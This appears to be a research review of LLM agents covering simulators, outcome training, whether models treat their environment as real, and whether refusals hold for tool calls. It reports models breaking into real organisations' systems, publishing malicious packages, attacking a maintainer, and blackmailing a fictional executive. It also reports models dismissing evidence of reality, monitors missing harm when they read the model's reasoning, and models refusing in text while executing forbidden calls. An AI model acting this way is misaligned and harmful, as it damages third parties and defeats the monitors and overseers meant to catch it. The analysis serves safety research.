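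The researchers also let agents play whole tasks inside the fine-tuned Qwen simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, replayed actions succeeded 96 percent as often as actions chosen in the real environment, averaged over seven agents. In WebShop, the figure was 67 percent. GPT-4o's figure there was 56 percent, but it rose to nearly 100 percent when the simulation started from real search results.

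These ratios can make a simulator look better than it is, because new successes can cancel out lost ones. Huang and colleagues found a ratio of 83 percent for Qwen3-8B in WebShop, yet the replayed actions solved only 34.5 percent of the tasks the agent had solved by acting directly.

Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether a prediction is useful. When Huang and colleagues removed the product the agent needed from a page, a standard measure of word overlap still gave the page 0.96 out of 1. When they removed only irrelevant products, it gave 0.80, although the agent could still make the right choice. They therefore trained a simulator with a reward based on the agent's next action:

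reward = −|ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page)|.

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference model assigns to the recorded next action, given the page. The reward is highest, at zero, when both pages make that action equally likely. Planning with this simulator raised success in WebShop only slightly further, to 25.5 percent for Qwen3-8B (three more of the 200 tasks) and 26.5 percent for GPT-4o (one more).

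The new reward helped more with simulators that are too easy. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, solved none of 200 TextWorld games in reality, but it appeared to solve 85 of them in the original simulator and 19 in the retrained one.

Even an imperfect simulator can help when a mistake would be permanent. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task. Li, Wang and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent, and GPT-5's rose from 51.0 to 53.3 percent. Allowing up to 50 checks reduced the gain for both. The researchers suggest that repeated checks fill the context with unusual material, which changes how the agent behaves.

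### Why errors grow with the length of the simulation

A simulator that looks several steps ahead starts each prediction from its previous one, errors included. In a simple model, each prediction adds a new error ε, and the environment multiplies the existing error by a factor L. Starting from no error, the total after k steps is

eₖ = ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), or kε when L = 1.

With ε = 0.01, the error after ten steps is about 0.02 if L is 0.5, 0.10 if L is 1, and 1.13 if L is 1.5. L is small for details that stop mattering, such as the colour of a product the agent never looks at again, and large when later events depend on the mistake. If a simulator wrongly predicts that the agent has found a key, it may then predict an open door and the contents of a room that the agent can't enter.

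*World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a bound under which the gap between simulated and real returns grows linearly with the number of steps and with the error per step. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested simulators of physical motion and found that error grew exponentially in one that predicts each state only from the previous state. Text-based world models can usually take the whole history as input, which should help, although the simulated part of that history contains their own mistakes.

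An agent that chooses among simulated futures by picking the action with the best predicted result will also tend to pick actions whose results the simulator overestimates. Looking further ahead therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of predicted facts fell with every added step, while the agent's success peaked at three steps.

An agent can reduce these errors by checking the real system during the simulation. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, consider systems that many people share, such as a company's files. An agent can't try out several plans there, because deleting a file in one trial removes it from all the others. Their simulator sends up to six read-only queries to the real system before each prediction, and can run short programs to work out exactly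 what a result would look like. The agent simulates up to 16 complete runs, picks the most promising, and executes only that one.

Across three benchmarks of office, customer-service and app tasks, this method scored an average of 40 percentage points higher than a simulator that predicts everything from a single prompt, and 12 points higher than a specially trained world model. Most of the advantage over the single-prompt simulator was there even with one imagined run, when there were no futures to choose between. The method then succeeded 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the single-prompt simulator. With 16 runs, the figures were 67.0 and 22.8 percent. The queries show only the system as it was before the simulation, so the simulator still has to keep track of everything the agent has done in its imagined run.

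Even perfect predictions don't guarantee better choices. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave models doing four game and robot tasks an exact copy of the environment to experiment in. Most models did worse on average with this copy than without it. Across these tasks and a set of visual questions with a less reliable simulator, some models used simulation in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and agents misused about 15 percent of the predicted futures. This resembles the value-policy gap, except that here the unused information is written out in the context. The GPT-5 models, OpenAI's newest in the study, did not do worse on average, so better models may have less of this problem.

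### Training on what happened

In written simulation, the harness organises the comparison, but training can instead build planning into the model's own choice of output. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a general shift from agents that follow a hand-built workflow to models that learn to plan and use tools through reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation teaches such tasks poorly because few complete records exist of how a person researches and writes a report, and checking a result can be easier than obtaining such records.

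The two objectives look like this:

| | Pretraining | Outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise −Σ log P(xₜ given x₁ … xₜ₋₁) | Maximise E[R(τ)] |
| Text | A recorded document x | A run τ, made up of the model's outputs and the results of executing them |
| What the score depends on | The probability the model gives to each recorded token | The reward R for the whole run |
| Tool results in the text | The model learns to predict them like any other text | The model reads them but usually isn't trained to predict them |

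The last row follows from how the gradient works. The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factors, the model's probabilities for what it writes and the environment's probabilities for what it returns. Changing the weights changes only the model's factors. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ mₜ ∇log P(yₜ given y₁ … yₜ₋₁)],

where yₜ is token t of the run and mₜ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for all others. Engineers call the second part of this rule loss masking. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) defines the same mask for agents that use a search engine, so that training improves how they search and not how well they imitate web pages. Without the mask, *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns, the model would learn to predict the search engine's output "as if it were the model's own choice".

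In the earlier example of renaming a file, training would adjust the probability of the `mv` command but not of the line "Exit code 0", even though the reward depends on what happened to the disk. Ordinary outcome training therefore never directly teaches the model to predict what its commands will do.

Some researchers add back training on tool results. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a second loss for predicting the next tool result. This loss gives less weight to tokens that are nearly impossible to guess, such as random identifiers, and none to tokens the model already predicts with confidence. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) also argues for training on results, because this changes how agents explore.

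### Two commands

Suppose two commands, A and B, are meant to repair a broken program. In the training text, people use A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. A works 30 percent of the time and B works 90 percent.

Pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, because these probabilities match the text. The gradient on each command's raw score, or logit, is then zero, so further training to imitate the text would not change the probabilities, even though A, the more likely command, usually fails.

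Outcome training starts from the same model and gives a reward of 1 for a working program and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is

J = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42.

The gradient on a command's logit is its probability times the difference between its own success rate and this average:

- for A, 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.42) = −0.096
- for B, 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.42) = +0.096.

Each update makes B more likely and A less likely. If training continued long enough, the model would almost always write B, and about 90 percent of its repairs would work.

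Developers often limit this drift with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. With a penalty of weight β, the best probability for each command is proportional to its original probability times exp(success rate/β). If β is 0.2, A gets 0.8 × e^1.5 ≈ 3.6 and B gets 0.2 × e^4.5 ≈ 18.0. Dividing by the total gives B a probability of about 0.83, and the expected success rate is about 0.80. The original preference for A still has some influence, but much less than the success rates do.

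If the success rates were reversed and the training text stayed the same, only the outcome gradient would change, to +0.096 for A and −0.096 for B. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it responds to effects in this way. This response also removes a premise from the argument that nothing rewards a predictor for steering the world. If the reward is flawed, the outcome gradient favours commands that exploit the flaw.

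### What this shows about an internal goal

This arithmetic doesn't require the model to represent a working program. A table with one number for each command would learn the same preference. After training, the model might write B because B is now the most likely continuation of such a request, as A was before. Training would have selected its outputs for their effects, but any plans it had could still be plans about what text to produce.

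To tell whether a model has a stored preference for B or a goal of repairing the program, we would need a form of the swap test in which B stops working after training. Success on tasks like those in training can't distinguish the two.

A model trained on many varied tasks may learn more than a table of preferred commands, because it can't store a preference for every case if the right command depends on details that differ each time. Representing what each command would do may then be the easiest way to earn reward. But a large set of rules linking error messages to fixes could also earn much of the reward, which would fit Singh and colleagues' finding that training on ordinary terminal tasks helped little once the environment changed without notice.

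### Before and after training

Task scores usually rise after outcome training, sometimes by a lot. When Liu and colleagues left out the final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns when to simulate and how far, success in ALFWorld fell from 88.6 to 71.4 percent. *CARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on planning benchmarks more than fine-tuning on correct solutions did. The likely reasons, according to the paper, are that the solutions often leave out the reasoning behind them and show only one of several valid plans, which the model may memorise.

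Better scores don't necessarily mean that a model knows more about its environment. Imitation can also teach a model about states. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tests whether models fine-tuned on example plans represent which facts hold in each state and which actions are possible there. The models generally represented these better when the examples covered many different states, as random sequences of actions do. A model can therefore learn how an environment works from examples that have no goal.

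Knowledge of results and outcome training seem to work best together. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) first fine-tuned small models to predict what their actions would do. This slightly lowered their success at first, but after reinforcement learning they overtook models without this training. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, agents that wrote both a plan and a prediction of the next state did better than those that wrote only a prediction, which did better than those that wrote only a plan. Free-form planning therefore doesn't fully replace predicting results, at least in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

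*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that supervised training to predict results changed a larger share of a model's weights, and preserved less of its earlier knowledge, than reinforcement learning did.

These comparisons mostly concern scores and weights. A more direct test would apply Luo and colleagues' action-value probes and learned edits to the same model before and after outcome training. If training mainly taught the model to use information it already had, the probes should do about as well as before, while the gap between the probes and the model's choices should shrink. If training taught the model something new about results, the probes should improve too.

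Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, combine written simulation with outcome training in one model. Before each action, their 2-billion-parameter model writes what it expects to happen and its estimated chance of success. Fine-tuning on examples in this format didn't help by itself. The model averaged 37.4 on seven sets of search questions, compared with 38.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its forecasts were often plausible but wrong. The researchers call this the format-capability gap.

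They had more success when they introduced forecasts earlier, in a large training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Another language model read recorded runs and summarized what happened next, and the researchers inserted these summaries before the corresponding actions. After this stage, fine-tuning with forecasts gave a score of 41.8, compared with 39.9 without them.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward accurate forecasts as well as correct answers. If q is the model's estimated chance of success, and I is 1 when the final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward for the estimate is

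I − (q − I)².

An estimate of 0.9 gets 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, which penalizes overconfidence. The final score was 50.6, compared with 46.1 for ordinary fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

A second reward checks whether keywords from the forecast appear later in the run. This favours accurate prediction, but the model also chooses the actions, so it can earn the same reward by making its forecast come true.

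## Whether models treat their outputs as real

A model that predicts the results of its commands also has to judge whether those commands will have real effects. It has to infer this from text, mainly the prompt's description of the environment and the output of its tools. A good enough simulator leaves no evidence either way, but there is usually some, and models often write down how they interpret it.

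Simulation belief is a model's stated or inferred view that its environment is staged and its outputs have no real effect. The word "belief" is used loosely, because researchers mostly measure it by reading a model's reasoning or by asking the model, and its answers may not match what drives its behaviour.

### Four cases

Models have treated their outputs as real and as not real, both when those outputs reached real systems and when they did not.

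| | Model treats the situation as real | Model treats it as staged |
|---|---|---|
| **Output reaches real systems** | Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company's systems after noting that the company was real | Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software while calling the internet a simulation |
| **Output reaches no real systems** | Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive after stating that it was in a real deployment | GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in a simulated exercise while stating that its tool results were fabricated |

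The most dangerous case is a model that mistakes reality for a test, because it may do things to real people that it would otherwise avoid. Most safety tests try to make the model believe the test is real, so that it shows what it would do in reality. If a model behaves badly in a test that it believes is a test, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have been correct that nobody could get hurt.

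The table simplifies what a model can be wrong about. A model might accept that its tools work but believe the people it meets are actors, or accept that a company is real but assume it has agreed to be attacked.

### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

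The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environments. They also set no limits on where the model could look for the text.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

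- Opus 4.7, the oldest, found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped because the system was real.
- Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its malicious package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems ran the package.
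- An internal research model broke into a company's application, which it took for part of the exercise. It later noticed that the system had no connection to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

Anthropic initially called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had described the models' situation incorrectly.

### Changing the evidence

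By September Anthropic had revised this view. In a longer assessment, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That model accidentally made its task impossible and tried to stop, but a fault in the harness kept it from quitting. The model then broke into a third party's systems. It never described them as simulated, but it took them to be part of the exercise.

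The researchers showed each tool result from Mythos 5's incident to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the context. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described the evidence that way at only 1 percent of its actions.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet access. Suppose the prompt makes a simulation 99 times as likely as reality, and each tool result is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. One result would lower the odds of a simulation only to 33 to 1. But five independent results from the more than 1,800 actions Mythos 5 took would multiply the odds of reality by 3⁵ = 243, making reality more than twice as likely as simulation.

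The model's tool results weren't independent evidence, since a perfect copy of the internet would produce all of them. Anyone who argues that it could have been in such a copy has to explain why someone would build one for an exercise. The internal research model did conclude that it was in a replica of the whole internet, after using about 50,000 tokens on the question.

Next, the researchers edited the transcripts and had the models continue them. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent.

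A more explicit edit worked much better. When a tool result stated that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, but in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

Opus 4.7 responded more to being told it lacked permission than to evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69 percent of continuations, and in about 67 percent when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero.

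The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because the model rarely repeated it. When the researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations. It always backed off if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did if they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. These statements changed the model's stated belief, much as activation patching changes a hidden state, and the results show that a firm statement about reality can control what this model does.

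### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered an incident in its cybersecurity tests on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the maintainer who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

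Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up, tested whether the model attacked them because it thought they were simulated characters.

Järviniemi and colleagues relied on the fact that a harness replaces long transcripts with summaries. They had Mythos 5's transcript summarised up to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added evidence about the maintainer in as many as 16 further edits, for example that the account was much older than the exercise. In the fully edited summary, they also stated that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

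The researchers either let the model continue its task from each version for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the situation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which the model prepared a further attack but didn't reach a harmful action.

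Other models showed a similar gap. The table compares this replay with a separate test in which AISI placed models in 100 new simulated scenarios, with an assigned target and outsiders the models could attack.

| Model | Replay: frequently attacked despite answering that it would harm real people | New scenarios: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | **60%** |
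| GPT-6 Astra | Excluded | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Yes | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Yes | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | No attacks | 0% |

Several models that frequently continued the attack in the replay rarely or never delivered one in the new scenarios. The two columns measure different things, but the difference may also be partly because Mythos 5 wrote the replay's summary, so the other models were continuing an attack already under way. The replay result also depends on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

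### Reasons for calling people simulated

Many of the attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did ranged by model from 11 to 57 percent in the replay, and from 40 percent for Mythos 5 to 99 percent in the new scenarios. These figures include only runs with an attack, so they can't show how often such reasoning prevents one.

When the models did argue that the maintainer was simulated, their arguments were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted them in the models' answers. Mythos 5 used the most. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, as it had in Anthropic's incident.

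Mythos 5 gave a circular argument in 34 percent of its answers. It reasoned that the exercise must have a solution, that attacking the maintainer was the way to solve it, and that the designers must therefore control the maintainer. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in dispute.

### Follow-up tests are simulations too

AISI could not repeat the attack on real people, so it had another model supply the tool results in all of its follow-up experiments. Any model that suspected a simulation was therefore right. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their main analysis of the replay because it noticed the simulation too often. In 89 percent of runs in the new scenarios, Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate still shows that it violated the limits of its task, but is weak evidence of what it would do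 to a real target.

Most of the other models stated this in fewer than 10 percent of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent. In the replay, Mythos 5 considered the possibility at all in only 9 percent of runs, so its results there are easier to trust. All of these experiments used cybersecurity exercises with the developers' cyber-misuse filters switched off, and they relied heavily on other models to classify the transcripts.

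A model can also recognise that researchers are testing its conduct, which is different from deciding that its targets are simulated. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 percent of the new scenarios. Anthropic's later models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so some of their apparent improvement may come from recognising the test.

Anthropic's earlier work on agentic misalignment (2025) compared how a model behaved when it said it was being evaluated with how it behaved when it said its situation was real. In a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before acting.

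| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

The model behaved far worse when it said the situation was real. The 2026 results seem to point the other way. In Anthropic's simulated versions of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. In every harmful run, the model treated something as fake in its reasoning. In about three-quarters of them, this was the whole environment. In the rest, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors.

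The two results are compatible if "not real" means different things to the model in the two settings. In the blackmail scenario, a model that suspects it is being evaluated has reason to think someone is judging its conduct. In a hacking exercise, a model that thinks its target is simulated has reason to think that attacking it is the assignment. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will always behave better, or always behave worse, when it doubts that its situation is real.

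The 2025 comparison also doesn't show that the stated belief caused the blackmail. The researchers sorted runs by what the model wrote, and whatever led it to write "real" in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its decision.

### Honest error, biased reasoning or uneven training

In another 2026 audit, Anthropic asks whether a model that does something harmful failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and proceeded anyway. An honest error would be a failure to recognise the harm. That reasonably explains how Anthropic's incidents began, since the prompts were wrong and such exercises often contain realistic details, but it doesn't explain well why Mythos 5 continued, given how many signs it dismissed. It also doesn't fit the AISI replay, where Mythos 5, given the same summary, both answered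 that the attack would harm a real person and continued the attack.

Both organisations conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased toward finishing its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and point out that all the invalid arguments they saw supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing for a false conclusion would need invalid arguments more often than one arguing for a true conclusion.

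The change over time is better evidence. Even with all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on. Another model reviewed the tool results from those runs and found evidence that the maintainer was unconnected to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and evidence of a connection in one. A cleaner test would reverse the incentive by using a task that the model could complete only if a certain person were real. If the model then called a simulated person real for weak reasons, the bias would probably come from the task.

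Language models' tendency to continue a text consistently could partly explain this, since by late in the incident the text contained hundreds of passages describing a simulation. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing in the context, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Its answers also changed abruptly when the harness replaced the transcript with a summary. After one such replacement, the share of answers acknowledging possible real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40 percent.

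In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against describing models in mental terms before ruling out simpler explanations. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on anecdotes and lacked proper controls. The recent investigations are better controlled than anecdotes, but the word "motivated" still implies more than they establish. Consistency with earlier text can explain why Mythos 5 persisted, but not why it first settled on the conclusion that let it continue, or why its answers contained more invalid arguments than those of the other models AISI tested.

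Uneven training could explain the gap between answers and actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, much as a refusal in chat may not carry over to tool calls. The mismatch resembles the value-policy gap Luo and colleagues found. This explanation is compatible with biased reasoning, since a model could assess harm well when asked and still reason badly when it has a task to finish.

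Testing this explanation requires information about training, which AISI didn't have. Anthropic checked its own records and found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes early in training and 2.0 percent late. This training therefore doesn't seem to have made biased reasoning more common. The most frequent form was an argument that the tests wouldn't check something. Only 0.5 percent of the flagged episodes involved claims that a situation wasn't real. Adding more training environments for alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but Anthropic found no single cause.

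Outcome training could still contribute, because it reinforces whatever reasoning comes before a rewarded result, including reasoning from a false premise. Developers also tend to train agents in staged environments, where "this is a simulation" would usually be true, so a model might get little practice in recognising exceptions. This is conjecture, and Anthropic's figures don't test it directly, because a correct statement that an environment is simulated needn't count as biased reasoning.

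A model's false premise that its environment is simulated can also mislead the systems meant to catch such behaviour. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when the transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50 percent when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the tool calls and their results.

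## Whether refusals learned in text hold for tool calls

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and they measure the result mostly by reading what the models write. Anyone who judges an agent by those measurements assumes that a model that refuses a harmful request in text will also refuse to carry it out with tool calls. Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt this, because it answered that its attack would harm a real person and continued the attack anyway.

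The assumption that refusals learned in text hold for tool calls is plausible if refusals come from recognising harm, because a model could recognise harm just as well before a tool call. It is less plausible if safety training mainly taught the model to write sentences like "I can't help with that" after certain requests. Writing such a sentence doesn't itself stop a tool call. If the model's output contains both a refusal and a valid tool call, a simple harness will show the user the refusal and run the call.

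### Refusing and calling in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, counted how often this happens. They gave six models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, simulated tools for fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. The tools returned invented personal data. The prompts asked for data the model wasn't supposed to access, often with a jailbreak, a trick meant to get around safety training. A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempts at least one forbidden tool call but refuses the request in its final message without revealing personal data.

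The researchers also varied the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the context. One version told the model to check that every action was authorised, and to explain why it couldn't comply instead of calling tools. Even with these instructions, there were 219 GAP cases in about 4,500 runs, and every model produced at least one.

That is only about 5 percent, but the total includes runs where the model never refused. Among runs with a refusal, the share that also had a forbidden call ranged from 1.0 percent for Claude to 31.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79.3 percent of the runs where it refused (211 of 266).

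These figures have a more innocent explanation in some cases. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message the model wrote after its last tool call, so the model may have looked up the data, realised what it was and declined to pass it on. Declining at that point would be a partial success for a database query, but too late for a bank transfer because the money would already have been sent.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found refusals that are harder to explain this way. They gave seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters a harmful request, a web address and a tool for fetching the page. In 33.6 percent of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in writing in the same turn, apparently before it had read the page. Fetching a page is a mild action, though, and its harm depends mostly on what the model does next.

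Counting tool calls alone can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 percent of harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer from memory in 64.5 percent of the remaining cases.

In Cartagena and Teixeira's results with a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 33 percent for the other models. But it made no tool calls at all in 74 percent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 percent of the time. Excluding the runs without calls is somewhat unfair to Claude, because making no call is a sensible response to a forbidden request. Still, the comparison suggests that the models differed mainly in whether they made any calls, and much less in how often they avoided forbidden ones when they did.

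### The same request with and without tools

All of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs included tools, so they can't show whether a model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. Gupta, Saha and colleagues made that comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026). They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful, in matched groups of three. One prompt in each group was a plain chat message, one came with tools, and one came with tools and added pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules, one for each tool, to judge whether a call was unsafe. For example, a call to the patient-record tool is unsafe if it requests protected health information.

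Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat).

Suppose a model receives these eight harmful requests:

| Request | In chat | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | **Unsafe call** |
| 2 | Refuses | No call |
| 3 | Refuses | Safe call |
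| 4 | Refuses | **Unsafe call** |
| 5 | Refuses | No call |
| 6 | Complies | Unsafe call |
| 7 | Complies | Unsafe call |
| 8 | Complies | No call |

The model makes unsafe calls on four of the eight requests, or 50 percent. It refused only the first five in chat and makes unsafe calls on two of those, so its conditioned divergence is 2/5, or 40 percent. Requests 6 and 7 don't count toward this figure because the model didn't refuse them in chat.

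This keeps a model from scoring badly just because it rarely refuses. Scores are still not fully comparable between models, since a model that refuses only the most blatant requests is judged on an easier set. A model can also get a low score by hardly using tools.

The table shows results for the version with tools but no added pressure. Each model received 384 harmful requests in each version. The last column covers only the one-third of those requests that came with a system prompt stressing safety.

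| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Conditioned divergence | Divergence with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | **52%** | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | **29%** | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | **23%** | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | **13%** | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | **10%** | 4% |

Refusal rates in chat don't predict the other columns well. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Command R had the lowest divergence, largely because it called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, though all of those calls were unsafe. Added pressure raised divergence to 66 percent for Qwen and 35 percent for Mistral, but not for the other three models.

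In one run, Gemma refused to retrieve a privileged legal file but offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool. It wrote that it had "only *simulated*" the call and would not execute it, yet the software recorded a real call with the setting for privileged files switched on. The model may have meant the call as an illustration. As with `mv` in a chat window and in a shell, whether a call is an illustration depends on the software that reads it. (Gupta and colleagues only recorded the calls, so no file was at stake.)

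Some of the rules can also flag a call just because its arguments contain a word like "bypass", which might appear in a legitimate search for the policy on bypassing an approval. The rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of the runs on benign requests, too few to explain most of the divergence. Llama's figures need more caution, because its rate of unsafe calls is 29 percent in the main results but between 45 and 61 percent at the start of the later experiments on its hidden states.

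A more serious objection is that the prompts differed in more than whether tools were available. The chat prompts never mention a tool, while the matching tool-use prompts often include an instruction to use a particular one. That wording itself might make the model more compliant.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection. The study took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, an existing test for agents, and varied only the instructions around each request and whether the model could see the tools. The requests themselves stayed the same. Refusal rates fell in all eight open models tested, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The table gives the rates for three of them.

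| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling the models that they were agents had little effect on refusal. Showing them the tools lowered refusal even when the instructions told them to answer in prose, and accounted for 23 to 62 percent of the total drop across the eight models. The rest came from telling them to make the call, so wording explains only part of the drop. The refusal rates aren't perfectly comparable, because another model judged the chat answers while software checked the tool runs for calls to the relevant functions.

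### The refusal direction when tools are present

A model might fail to refuse a tool request because it no longer registers the harm, or because it registers the harm and acts anyway. Gupta and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in the hidden states just before each model began its reply. They calculated it from the chat prompts in the same way that Gong and colleagues calculated their tool-call direction:

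r = mean of h (harmful requests) − mean of h (benign requests), scaled to length 1.

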